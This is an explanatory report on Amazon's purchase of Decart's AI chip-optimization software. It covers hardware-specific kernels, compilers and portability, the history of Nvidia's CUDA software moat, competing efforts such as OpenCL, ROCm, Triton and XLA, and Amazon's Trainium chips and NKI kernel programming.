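# Amazon's purchase of Decart's chip-optimization software and Nvidia's software advantage in AI

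## Why AI software is tied to the chip it runs on

On 23 November 2026 Amazon agreed to buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack and to hire the three founders of Decart, an Israeli startup, along with their team. The software makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on chips from several makers. Bloomberg's source put the price at about $7.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). Amazon designs its own chip, Trainium, and pitches it as a rival to Nvidia's. Peddie (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, interpreted the deal as an attempt to counter Nvidia's advantage with developers.

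Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPU and Meta's MTIA are all AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Every accelerator can do it, but the instructions that make one accelerator do it well are of little use on another.

### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Developers write models in a framework, a library that supplies common operations. The dominant framework is PyTorch. To multiply a 1,024-by-2,048 matrix by a 2,048-by-4,096 matrix in PyTorch, a developer writes `x @ w`, whichever chip the model runs on. The developer names the device elsewhere in the program, using "cuda" for an Nvidia GPU or "neuron" for Trainium.

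The next steps depend on the chip. AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, a guide from Amazon's cloud arm to its PyTorch software, describes the steps for Trainium. PyTorch looks up the Trainium version of the operation, and Amazon's software rewrites it in StableHLO, an intermediate notation shared by tools for several makers' chips. A compiler then translates the StableHLO into a file of instructions that only Trainium can execute. Compilers of this sort usually also rearrange the work to make it run faster. On an Nvidia GPU, the same line of PyTorch typically calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of ready-made matrix routines.

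In either case, the accelerator ultimately runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of the model. *Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a matrix-multiplication kernel for the first generation of Trainium, and almost every line of it depends on features of the chip. The engine that multiplies matrices accepts only blocks, called tiles, of at most 128 by 128 numbers from the left-hand matrix and 128 by 512 from the right-hand one. The left-hand matrix must also arrive with its rows and columns swapped. For the multiplication above, the kernel therefore divides the result into 64 tiles and builds each in 16 steps, so one line of PyTorch becomes 1,024 small multiplications. At each step, the kernel copies one tile of each input from the accelerator's main memory into a small buffer beside the arithmetic units, multiplies the two, and adds the product to a running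 total in a second buffer. After the sixteenth step, it copies the finished tile back to main memory, and the programmer plans all of this copying by hand.

A GPU kernel would also use tiles, but it would divide the work among thousands of threads, each handling its own elements. The GPU's hardware keeps recently used data nearby and switches to other threads when some are waiting for memory. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triton for MTIA* that on Meta's MTIA-2i, software has to manage this work. It issues commands for whole blocks of data, moves the blocks in and out of local memory, and orders the commands to keep the units busy. Trainium has a third design, with four different engines running in parallel. Kothari and colleagues built a tool that writes Trainium kernels automatically, and they expect that extending it to GPUs or MTIA would require rethinking how it chooses instructions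 and combines operations.

| Layer | On an Nvidia GPU | On Trainium | Does the code carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | `x @ w` in PyTorch | The same line | Yes, apart from the device name |
| Compiler | Nvidia's compilers | Amazon's Neuron compiler | The input largely does, the output does not |
| Kernel | CUDA code, or a language such as Triton | NKI, Amazon's kernel language | Seldom without changes |
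| Chip | Nvidia machine code | Neuron executable file | No |

The code becomes specific to a chip somewhere inside the compiler, at a level most developers never look at. Someone has to work at that level to support a new accelerator, which needs a working implementation of every PyTorch operation its customers' models use. Zhu and colleagues count more than 540 operations in PyTorch's full library. The work continues because each new model design, number format and chip revision requires new low-level code, according to *JAXBench* (2026), a set of test problems for AI-written TPU kernels.

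### Training, inference and the cost of moving data

Training makes a model from data. The chips run examples through the model in large batches and, after each batch, adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference means running the finished model for users. Language model inference has two phases, which Ma and Patterson (2026) describe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prefill resembles training because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. In decode for a single user, by contrast, the chip must fetch the weights again for every new token and uses each one only once.

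Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace follows from a simple rule, the roofline model, which the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses throughout:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives figures for an ordinary computer processor, not an accelerator. The processor performs about 1 trillion operations a second and its memory delivers about 50 billion bytes a second, so it must perform 20 operations on each byte to stay busy. Single-user decoding with weights of half a byte each requires only four operations per byte. Memory therefore limits the processor to 50 billion times four, or 200 billion operations a second, which is a fifth of its peak, and doubling its arithmetic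 speed would not make it generate text faster.

Accelerators have much faster memory than this, but their arithmetic speed has grown even more. Between 2012 and 2022, according to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Most of a data-center GPU's arithmetic units therefore sit idle while it decodes, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). Serving many users together helps, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. It does not help with the data the model stores for each conversation, which the chip must read separately for every user.

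The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs can fall well short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-user decoding of models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the H100, which has roughly eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27% of its own peak. So reducing memory traffic is often the first step, but on a fast chip other factors may also limit speed.

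### Kernel fusion

The standard way to reduce that traffic is kernel fusion, which joins several kernels into one so that intermediate results need not travel to memory and back. Attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others, makes a good example because it has three steps. The first multiplies two matrices, Q and K, to get a table of scores, S. The second, called softmax, turns each row of S into weights that add up to one, giving a table P. The third multiplies P by another matrix, V, to get the output, O. Counting one trip each time a whole matrix moves to or from main memory:

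| Step | Three separate kernels | One fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply Q by K | Read Q, read K, write S | Read Q, read K |
| Softmax | Read S, write P | None |
| Multiply P by V | Read P, read V, write O | Read V, write O |
| Total | 8 trips | 4 trips |

The saving is larger than the number of trips suggests, because the four that disappear carry the most data. With 4,096 tokens and 128 numbers per token, Q, K, V and O hold about half a million numbers each, while S and P hold nearly 17 million each. The separate kernels move about 69 million numbers and the fused one about 2 million. A real fused kernel saves less, because K and V do not fit into the chip's small buffers and the kernel has to read parts of them repeatedly. *GPU Goldmines* (Sharma, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes FlashAttention, the best-known kernel of this type, which fuses exactly these steps.

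PyTorch has a compiler that fuses simpler operations automatically. Zhu and colleagues report that when Meta used it to train a recommendation model on MTIA-2i, the generated kernels combined 3.9 operations on average and ran 31% faster than the handwritten kernels they replaced. The whole model processed only 4% more queries per second because it spent most of its running time in other code, so a customer's savings can be much smaller than the speedup on selected kernels.

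Fusion also ties software more closely to its chip, because how much a kernel can combine depends on how much the chip's local buffers hold (384 kilobytes for each of MTIA-2i's processing elements). A fusion that speeds up work on one accelerator may overflow the buffers of another. Kothari and colleagues' tool tries many arrangements of the same computation, with different tile sizes and fusions, and keeps the fastest. In tests on Trainium using the same chip and mathematics, its kernels beat the output of Amazon's own compiler by up to 3.7 times on single operations and up to 19 times on sequences of several. Those are the best results from 20 tests and are a poor guide to the average.

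### How much of a chip the software uses

Engineers often express the quality of this fitting as model FLOPS utilization, or MFU: the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the computation the model actually requires. (FLOPS are floating-point operations per second.) For a language model,

MFU = (operations the model requires per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

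Only necessary operations count in the numerator of MFU, so if the software computes something twice to save memory, the chip is busier but MFU does not rise.

*Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Trainium3's peak as 2.52 petaflops, or 2.52 quadrillion operations a second, when it works with 8-bit numbers. As an illustration, a chip with that peak does about 1.0 petaflops of useful work at an MFU of 40% and about 2.0 at 80%. A job that needs 100 petaflops of useful work therefore takes 100 chips at the lower MFU and 50 at the higher. Software that doubled MFU would be worth as much to the owner of a large data center as a second set of chips, and would avoid the cost of the electricity to run them.

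However, MFU figures are hard to compare across workloads, number formats and chips. A respectable score in training would be out of reach in single-user decoding, where memory limits how fast the chip can do arithmetic. A chip's peak also depends on the number format, so the same run can score differently against the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks. A slow chip with a high MFU may do less work than a fast chip with a low one.

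### Two kinds of portability

Saying that AI code "runs on any chip" may mean that it has functional portability, so the same code runs correctly on different chips, or that it also has performance portability, so it uses each chip well. Amazon's PyTorch software can provide the first without the second. AWS explains that in PyTorch's step-by-step mode, an operation that has no Trainium version runs on the host computer's ordinary processor, with a warning. The model still works, but without using the Trainium chip for that step.

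Even the first kind takes some effort. Meta moved 16 kernels from GPUs to MTIA-2i, all written in Triton, a language meant to hide the details of the hardware. Eleven carried over directly and ran fast enough to use. Some kernels had relied, without their developers noticing, on certain GPUs filling unused positions with zeros. MTIA left the old values in place, so the results were wrong until the team fixed the code. Of the five kernels that needed rewriting, three took only minor changes, but Zhu and colleagues had to adopt a different optimization strategy for the most complex ones.

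Sharma and colleagues measured the second kind. They used WebGPU, a web standard that lets a browser run the same kernel on different makers' GPUs, and tuned matrix multiplication separately for four consumer devices, from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. Settings tuned on one device reached, on average, 77% of the speed possible on another. Simple rules drawn from a database of earlier measurements raised this to about 90% on devices already in the database, so software can recover some of the loss through tuning. The multiplications that dominate decoding were much less sensitive to the settings. All four devices were GPUs, which differ less from each other than from Trainium, so the 77% is not an estimate for a move from a GPU to Trainium.

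*Meganeura* (2026), which presents a system for running models through general graphics interfaces, uses a stricter score. It rates a program on each machine against the best time anyone achieved there, then takes the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to weak results, so 90% on one chip and 45% on another gives 60%. A machine on which the program fails counts as zero. On training, the chip makers' own libraries scored 0.93 and the portable system scored 0.52. On full-size inference, the scores were close, at 0.81 and 0.75. If that pattern holds for larger systems, inference is easier than training to move between chips.

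### Switching cost and the software moat

A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in moving work from one maker's chips to another's. It includes the engineering work of rewriting and retuning kernels and finding errors, as well as any performance lost after the move. Suppose a rival chip with the same peak speed rents for 30% less, but the customer's code runs at only 77% of its previous efficiency. Each unit of work then costs 0.70 ÷ 0.77, or 91% of what it did before. The customer saves 9% rather than 30%, and must still pay the engineers out of that saving.

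Zhu and colleagues note that hand optimizations do not carry over well between generations of hardware, so a customer who stays with one chipmaker still has to redo part of the work. The burden of switching is only the extra work it requires beyond that.

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, includes compilers, libraries and tools, and it runs only on Nvidia chips. The press calls the protection Nvidia gets from the resulting switching costs its software moat. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the investor Guo Tao called customers' migration costs extremely high but gave no figure (Lu, 2026, *亚马逊收购Decart DOS优化栈，自研芯片软件生态补位战提速*). These costs vary by customer. A company that runs a common model in plain PyTorch depends on kernels that other people wrote, so it can switch once someone has written good ones for another chip, while a laboratory with years of its own CUDA kernels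 has to port them itself.

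## 2006 to 2024: how CUDA made Nvidia's chips hard to leave

In the early 2000s, graphics chips (GPUs) were good at arithmetic but hard to program, and a scientist who wanted to run a simulation on one usually had to rewrite the calculation as a drawing task. Researchers at Stanford University wrote a language called Brook that automated some of this work. AMD's first tools for general computing on GPUs also predate Nvidia's, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, so it is hard to attribute Nvidia's later lead to rivals missing the opportunity.

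On 8 November 2006, Nvidia (2006) unveiled CUDA along with a compiler that let people program its GPUs in C, a language many of them already knew. A public beta followed in February 2007, and Nvidia (2007) suggested uses such as seismic processing for oil companies, bioscience and financial modeling. Nvidia said that year that a compiled kernel would adapt to chips with more or fewer processors, so programmers did not have to write for one particular GPU.

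Nvidia also kept its GPUs compatible from one generation to the next and sold a single line of them for every purpose. Chris Lattner, who runs Modular, a maker of competing software, counts this among the main reasons for CUDA's success (*Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, 2025). A student could learn CUDA on a gaming PC and later run the same code in a data center. Nvidia accepted some inefficiency in cost and power in return for this compatibility. In 2012, researchers used two of its gaming cards, GeForce GTX 580s, to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network. AlexNet's success set off the modern boom in neural networks, and CUDA became the usual way to run them.

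### The libraries

A group that wanted to train neural networks on GPUs at that time still had to write its own kernels. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *cuDNN* that the kernels took a long time to optimize and that every group had to optimize them again for each new chip. Linear algebra did not have this problem because programmers had long shared a standard set of matrix routines, and cuBLAS was Nvidia's version. Chetlur and colleagues, most of whom worked at Nvidia, wrote a similar library for neural networks. When they added it to Caffe, a popular framework of the time, performance on a standard model rose by 36% and memory use fell.

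Training on many chips at once required another library, NCCL. Each chip works on its own share of a batch and calculates adjustments to the weights. Before the next batch starts, every chip needs the sum of those adjustments. NCCL adds them up and sends the total to all the chips. Nvidia designs NCCL together with its own network equipment.

When Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2016, Nvidia tuned its libraries for both frameworks. Lattner argues that Google and Meta let it do so because their best engineers had more urgent projects. Both frameworks ran fast on Nvidia's GPUs as a result, but much of that speed came from Nvidia's code, which users could not move to another company's chips.

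### What a user had to redo

A customer who left CUDA therefore gave up much more than a programming language.

| Layer | What the customer had | What the customer had to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Kernels in CUDA | Convert or rewrite them, then tune them for the new chip |
| Libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | Switch to the new maker's libraries and check their results and speed |
| Debugging tools | Nvidia's Nsight programs | Learn other tools for finding errors and slow steps |
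| Engineers | People who knew Nvidia's chips | Retrain them or hire others |
| New research | Code that its inventors wrote for CUDA | Wait for someone to port it, or do the porting |
| Production code | A system with known behavior | Test everything again, often while running both systems |

The language may have been the easiest part of CUDA to replace. In *A Performance Comparison of CUDA and OpenCL*, Karimi, Dickson and Hamze (2010) converted CUDA kernels to OpenCL, an open standard for programming chips from many makers. The conversion needed only minimal changes with Nvidia's compiler, but more changes to compile with tools from ATI, AMD's graphics brand.

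Libraries caused more trouble, according to *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (2024), for which Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen spent five months comparing AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator, with Nvidia's H100 and H200. AMD had two matrix libraries, one of them better optimized for the MI300X. For a couple of months, one of PyTorch's two common commands for multiplying matrices called the slower library. Even the better library usually picked the wrong method for the matrices at hand. Users could have the software search for a better method, a step they did not need on Nvidia's chips, but the search took an hour or two per model and they had to repeat it after minor changes to their code.

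Nvidia's ready-made software packages also included its debugging tools, while AMD's left out the equivalent. Engineers' skills were harder to replace. A CUDA programmer has to group memory transfers into large blocks, keep reused data close to the arithmetic units, and divide the work among the GPU's processors. Even people with years of practice find this difficult, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Triton* (2021). Much of this skill is specific to Nvidia's hardware, so it is less useful on a chip with a different design.

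New research tended to reach Nvidia's chips first. FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature for trying out variants of attention, worked on Nvidia GPUs from August 2024 but still did not fully work on AMD's that December. On models such as Mistral 7B, which uses one of these variants, Patel and colleagues found that the H100 and H200 ran more than 2.5 times as fast as the MI300X with AMD's released software. Owners of older Nvidia chips could miss out too. Lattner notes that FlashAttention-3, a 2024 version of the fused kernel described earlier, was written only for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

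Patel and colleagues found many bugs in the parts of PyTorch that Meta did not use on AMD chips, so a company whose programs differed from Meta's could expect to run into errors that nobody had yet reported.

### OpenCL

OpenCL was the first broad attempt to give programmers an alternative to CUDA, and it did much of what its designers intended. *An Exploration of OpenCL for a Numerical Relativity Application* (2010) describes an OpenCL physics simulation that ran at least ten times faster on Nvidia or AMD GPUs than on Intel or IBM processors.

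Early tests gave different results on whether OpenCL was slower than CUDA. Karimi and colleagues found CUDA faster on the same Nvidia hardware. *Astrophysical Supercomputing with GPUs* (2010) cites a calculation of gravitational wave sources that ran equally fast in both, and a benchmarking company that put the two within 5% of each other. *Benchmarking OpenCL, OpenACC, OpenMP, and CUDA* (2017) found comparable speeds on most of the programs it tested. OpenCL was much faster on some of the others, and CUDA on the rest. So neither language was consistently faster on Nvidia's chips.

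Lattner, who worked on OpenCL from 2008, attributes its limited success partly to how companies ran it. In Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5*, he calls the problem "open coopetition" because the firms that had to agree on the standard were also competing to sell chips. Nvidia didn't need other companies' agreement and released a new version of CUDA with each major generation of its hardware.

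### Why portable code often ran slowly

Developers usually choose a portable kernel's tile sizes and fusions by tuning it on one chip, and those settings may work poorly on another. A compiler can adjust some of them, but only if someone has programmed it to account for the new chip. Any operation that lacks a fast version for that chip also slows the program.

For years, engineers argued about portability without an agreed way to measure it. Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, complained that papers announced success by standards of their own choosing. They proposed the score that *Meganeura* later used, the harmonic mean of a program's efficiency on each platform, or zero if it fails on any of them:

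performance portability = number of platforms ÷ sum of (1 ÷ efficiency on each platform)

For efficiencies of 80%, 40% and 40%, the formula gives

3 ÷ (1/0.8 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.4) = 3 ÷ 6.25 = 0.48, or 48%.

Suppose each platform receives a job that the best possible program would finish in one hour. The program being scored takes 1.25 hours on one platform (80% efficiency) and 2.5 hours on each of the other two (40%). It needs 6.25 hours for three hours' worth of work, so its score is 48%, compared with an ordinary average of 53%. Developers raise the score most by speeding up the program on the slow platforms. Raising the 80% to 100% would lift the score only to 50%, while raising one of the 40% figures to 60% would lift it to 55%.

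The score also depends on what counts as full efficiency. Pennycook and colleagues allow either the chip's theoretical peak or the best speed any program has reached on it. In an invented example with four platforms, the same program scores 14% against the theoretical peak and 43% against the best speed reached.

They applied the measure to published results from a memory-speed benchmark, using the best observed speed as the standard. The CUDA version scored 98.5% on four Nvidia GPUs, but its score fell to zero when they added five ordinary processors, which CUDA did not support. The OpenCL version ran on all nine devices. It scored 99.7% on the GPUs but only 46% on the processors, for a combined 61%.

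Pennycook and colleagues deliberately left programmers' effort out of the measure. *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023) notes that a program isn't penalized for having separate code for each chip. A company could hire three teams to write three versions and still score 100%. The measure therefore shows how well a program runs once it has been moved to another chip, but most of the cost of switching comes from adapting the program to that chip.

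### ROCm, ZLUDA and Nvidia's license

AMD's answer to CUDA is a software platform called ROCm. It includes HIP, which lets developers convert CUDA source code and recompile it for AMD's GPUs. AMD also built many of its AI libraries by modifying Nvidia's open ones. RCCL, which handles communication between AMD chips, is a modified copy of NCCL. This saved AMD from starting from scratch, but Nvidia had written the originals for its own hardware, and AMD had fewer people and machines to adapt them. The RCCL team had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300X chips, according to Patel and colleagues. Nvidia's H100s were 10% to 25% faster than MI300Xs in training tests that used two servers of each.

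HIP doesn't help someone who has only the compiled program. The developer Andrzej Janik began ZLUDA for that case in 2020. It is a translation layer that converts a compiled CUDA program's instructions for another maker's chip as the program runs. Janik first wrote it for Intel's GPUs. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* recounts that AMD hired him in 2022 to adapt it, and that many real programs then ran on AMD GPUs without any work by their developers.

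Nvidia's *EULA* (2025) prohibits decompiling or reverse engineering the CUDA kit's output in order to translate it for another maker's platform. It also allows developers to use the kit only for applications that will run on systems with Nvidia GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024), the ban on translation had been online since 2021, and Nvidia later added it to the files that users install. Developers may still recompile their own source code with another maker's tools, so the ban mainly affects people who rely on someone else's compiled program.

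AMD stopped paying for ZLUDA in 2024. Janik published the code with AMD's approval, but that August AMD asked him to take it down. Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA* linked the request to possible legal trouble over Nvidia's terms. That is plausible, but AMD gave no public reason in the article. Janik rebuilt the software with money from an undisclosed sponsor, then lost that funding too. By version 6, in 2026, ZLUDA was a weekend project again, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. It had shown that translation could work, but a company running a large service on it would have relied on one programmer and faced an unsettled legal question.

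### Google's compiler, XLA

Google depended less on Nvidia because it had its own chip, the TPU, and its own software for it. Google's XLA compiler translates all of a model's operations together for a particular chip. JAX, a Google framework that uses XLA, works especially well on TPUs.

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) shows how far this helped people who did not write in JAX. The study sampled 63 functions each from PyTorch and JAX and 65 from TensorFlow, then ran the frameworks' own tests for them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. The 20 most popular functions did no better than the rest. Of the PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU.

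The slowdowns varied widely. One sorting function went from 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU to 948 on the TPU, while convolution, the main operation in image-recognition networks, went only from 46 to 67. Many of the tests were so short that one-time steps, such as compiling the code, may account for much of the difference. A long training run would spread that time over many repetitions, so the results are a poor guide to how fast a complete model would run. But 92% of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU, which shows that the TPU itself was not the main obstacle. Google's difficulty was that most researchers outside the company wrote in PyTorch by then.

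### Triton and PyTorch 2

OpenAI released Triton in July 2021 to let researchers write fast kernels without learning CUDA. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for individual threads and has to coordinate those threads, while a Triton programmer writes instructions for a whole block of numbers and the compiler arranges the threads. In the softmax step of attention, for example, each copy of a Triton kernel loads one row of scores, normalizes it and writes it back. The compiler groups the memory transfers, manages the fast memory on the chip and schedules the work inside each of the GPU's processors. The programmer still decides how to split the job into blocks and spread them across processors.

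OpenAI's researchers wrote a Triton kernel of under 25 lines that matched the performance of cuBLAS on 16-bit matrix multiplication, and other kernels up to twice as efficient as PyTorch's equivalents. At first, Triton supported only Nvidia's chips, but other chipmakers could add a final compilation stage for their own hardware without changing the language. By November 2024, Red Hat was promoting Triton for AI accelerators in general in *Democratizing AI Accelerators and GPU Kernel Programming using Triton*.

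Triton became much more important with PyTorch 2, which came out in March 2023. Earlier versions of PyTorch carried out each operation as soon as the program reached it. This made errors easy to find and helped PyTorch overtake TensorFlow, but the chip had to write every intermediate result to memory. To reduce memory traffic, PyTorch's developers kept adding operations that combined several others. The total eventually passed 2,000, according to *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* (Patel, 2023), though other counts are far lower, depending on how they treat variants. Programmers quickly optimized each new operation for Nvidia's GPUs, and any company that wanted full PyTorch support on another chip had to make every operation work there too.

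PyTorch 2 records the operations in a program as a graph before running them and rewrites the graph in terms of about 250 basic operations. Its compiler reduces these to about 50, decides which to fuse, and generates the kernels, using Triton code for GPUs. A chipmaker can instead feed the graph of basic operations to its own compiler. PyTorch's developers tried the graph recorder on 7,000 PyTorch projects, and it worked without changes on over 99% of them. PyTorch 2 also raised training performance on Nvidia's A100 by 86%.

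### Was CUDA's hold breaking?

In January 2023, Patel argued that PyTorch 2 and Triton would permanently weaken Nvidia's software advantage. Researchers already wrote in PyTorch, and few of them wrote CUDA. If PyTorch 2 and Triton could generate the kernels, a rival chipmaker would have to support a few hundred basic operations instead of 2,000, and its customers would not have to rewrite their models. Buyers could then compare chips on speed and price. At the time, though, Triton officially supported only Nvidia's chips.

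In December 2024, the same publication, SemiAnalysis, published a reply, with Patel as first author. On paper, AMD's MI300X was faster than Nvidia's H100, with an advertised 1,307 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic compared with 989.5 trillion. But in matrix multiplications taken from the training of a Meta model, Patel and colleagues measured about 620 trillion on the MI300X and 720 trillion on the H100, or 47% and 73% of the advertised peaks. The MI300X result relied on a special version of the software that an AMD engineer had put together for them. That version took about five hours to build, while Nvidia's standard version could be installed with one line of code. The MI300X ran even slower with AMD's public release.

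AMD's hardware was capable of more than this. A few days before publication, AMD supplied an unfinished software build with which the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on two tests based on Meta's Llama models, though it still lost on two others. The MI300X cost less to own than the Nvidia chips, but customers got less training for their money with AMD's public software, which changed with the custom builds.

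The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest. PyTorch 2 and Triton reduced the number of kernels a rival had to write, as Patel had predicted, but they could not ensure that AMD's matrix library chose the right method or that AMD caught errors before a release. PyTorch's automated tests ran on hundreds of Nvidia GPUs, and Patel and colleagues urged AMD to contribute thousands of its own. By 2024, Nvidia's advantage came more from continuing work on libraries and testing than from the CUDA language.

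Nvidia's software advantage also mattered mainly for work that kept changing. AMD's customers used its chips for inference, where they could write kernels by hand for a few models and keep using them. A laboratory that changed its models every week could not do this. *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (Lattner, 2025) makes a harsher assessment, that neither XLA nor Triton had come close to replacing CUDA, but Lattner's company sells an alternative to all three. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reports that AMD stepped up its software work after the December article. Meanwhile, Nvidia worked with OpenAI to make Triton run well on Nvidia's next generation of chips.

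## 2015 to October 2026: Amazon's Trainium chips and the software for them

Amazon's chip business began in 2015, when the company bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, according to *Amazon Trainium* (2025), a study by the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. Annapurna's first products for Amazon were Nitro cards, which take networking and security work off a server's main processor, and Graviton, a general-purpose processor. Inferentia, an AI accelerator for inference, followed in 2019. Trainium, which Annapurna designed for training AI models, reached customers in October 2022.

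Amazon promoted Trainium on price. At the launch, AWS promised savings of up to 50% on the cost of training a model compared with similar GPU-based servers. Trainium used the same software kit, Neuron, as Inferentia. AWS said at the time that Neuron's software for training consisted of a compiler, extensions for frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, a library for running compiled programs on the chip, and developer tools. In principle, this gave Amazon an equivalent to most of what CUDA offered.

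### The generations of Trainium

| | Trainium1 | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (targets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General availability | October 2022 | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Peak speed, petaflops | 0.19 (16-bit) | 0.67 (16-bit), 1.3 (8-bit) | 2.52 (8-bit) | 10 times Trainium3 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | About 25 |
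| Most chips in one tightly linked system | 16 | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |

The last row matters because large models don't fit on one chip, and the chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results. Amazon sold Trainium2 in two versions, which SemiAnalysis described in December 2024. One linked 16 chips in a four-by-four grid, and the other linked 64 in a four-by-four-by-four grid. The edges of each grid wrap around, but each chip links directly only to its neighbors, so data in the larger version may need six hops to reach the farthest chip. For Trainium3, Amazon added a switch that lets any chip reach any other, and AWS lists twice the bandwidth between chips. This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network that may sit on different chips.

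Trainium3 came out a year after Trainium2, a pace that observers compared with Nvidia's yearly releases (Jander, *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3*, 2025). Trainium4 will take longer. When Amazon announced it in December 2025, it aimed for six times Trainium3's computing speed and four times its memory bandwidth. At AWS's re:Invent conference a year later, Amazon raised those goals to ten and five times (智东西, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*, 2026). Amazon's engineers had used AI agents to run hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use. The agents took less than a week to do work that used to take months, and they made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

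The tenfold figure is probably for 4-bit arithmetic, because Amazon's original sixfold goal was for 4-bit arithmetic and its 8-bit goal was only threefold. Memory bandwidth would grow only fivefold, so work limited by it, such as generating text for a single user, would speed up at most fivefold. By the roofline rule, Trainium3 must perform about 500 operations on each byte it fetches to reach its peak speed. Under the new targets, Trainium4 would have to perform about 1,000.

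Amazon's other new product at the conference, Trainium3SR, is meant for that kind of work. It pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps its data in SRAM, a fast memory built into the chip. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the SRAM chip generates the answer (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's own model, Ergo, produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. Amazon designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together, so other models may gain less. Customers can use Trainium3SR only in a limited preview for now.

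Opinions of Amazon's progress differ. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* calls AWS a laggard in AI chips, while Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, think Amazon has finally proven itself. Amazon still buys from Nvidia. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in his conference speech that AWS would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

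### Writing a kernel for Trainium

Trainium's hardware asks more of the programmer than a GPU does, though in some ways it is also easier to understand. A Trainium2 chip has eight cores, and each core has four engines that work at the same time:

- The tensor engine multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 arithmetic units. Each unit passes numbers on to its neighbors, so the grid rarely has to go back to memory.
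- The vector engine works along rows of numbers, for example to find a sum or a maximum.
- The scalar engine applies a function, such as an exponential, to each number separately.
- The GpSimd engine is a group of small general-purpose processors for operations that suit none of the others, such as picking out the largest values in a list.

Separate data-movement engines copy data between main memory and the core's working buffer. The programmer has to plan these copies by hand, as in the matrix-multiplication kernel described earlier.

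Programmers control all this through NKI, the Neuron Kernel Interface, which developers use from Python. Many of its commands correspond to single instructions on the chip. The developer marks a Python function with `@nki.jit`, and Amazon's compiler turns it into a kernel. Take the softmax step of attention from the earlier example, with a table of 4,096 by 4,096 scores. The working buffer has 128 partitions, and each can hold one row, so the kernel goes through the table in 32 tiles of 128 rows. For each tile, it takes these steps:

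| Step | Engine | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Data movement | Copies 128 rows of scores from main memory into the working buffer |
| Find the maximum | Vector | Finds the largest score in each row |
| Take exponentials | Scalar | Subtracts the row's maximum from each score and takes the exponential |
| Normalize | Vector | Adds up each row and divides every number in it by the total |
| Store | Data movement | Copies the finished rows back to main memory |

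Subtracting the maximum prevents the exponentials from growing too large for the number format, and it cancels out in the division.

A kernel that finished one tile before starting the next would leave most of the core idle. A better kernel loads one tile while the scalar engine works on the one before it and the results of a still earlier tile are copied out. For this, the programmer has to reserve separate space in the buffer for each tile in progress. At two bytes per number, a tile of this size takes a megabyte, so several fit, but they leave less room for everything else the kernel needs.

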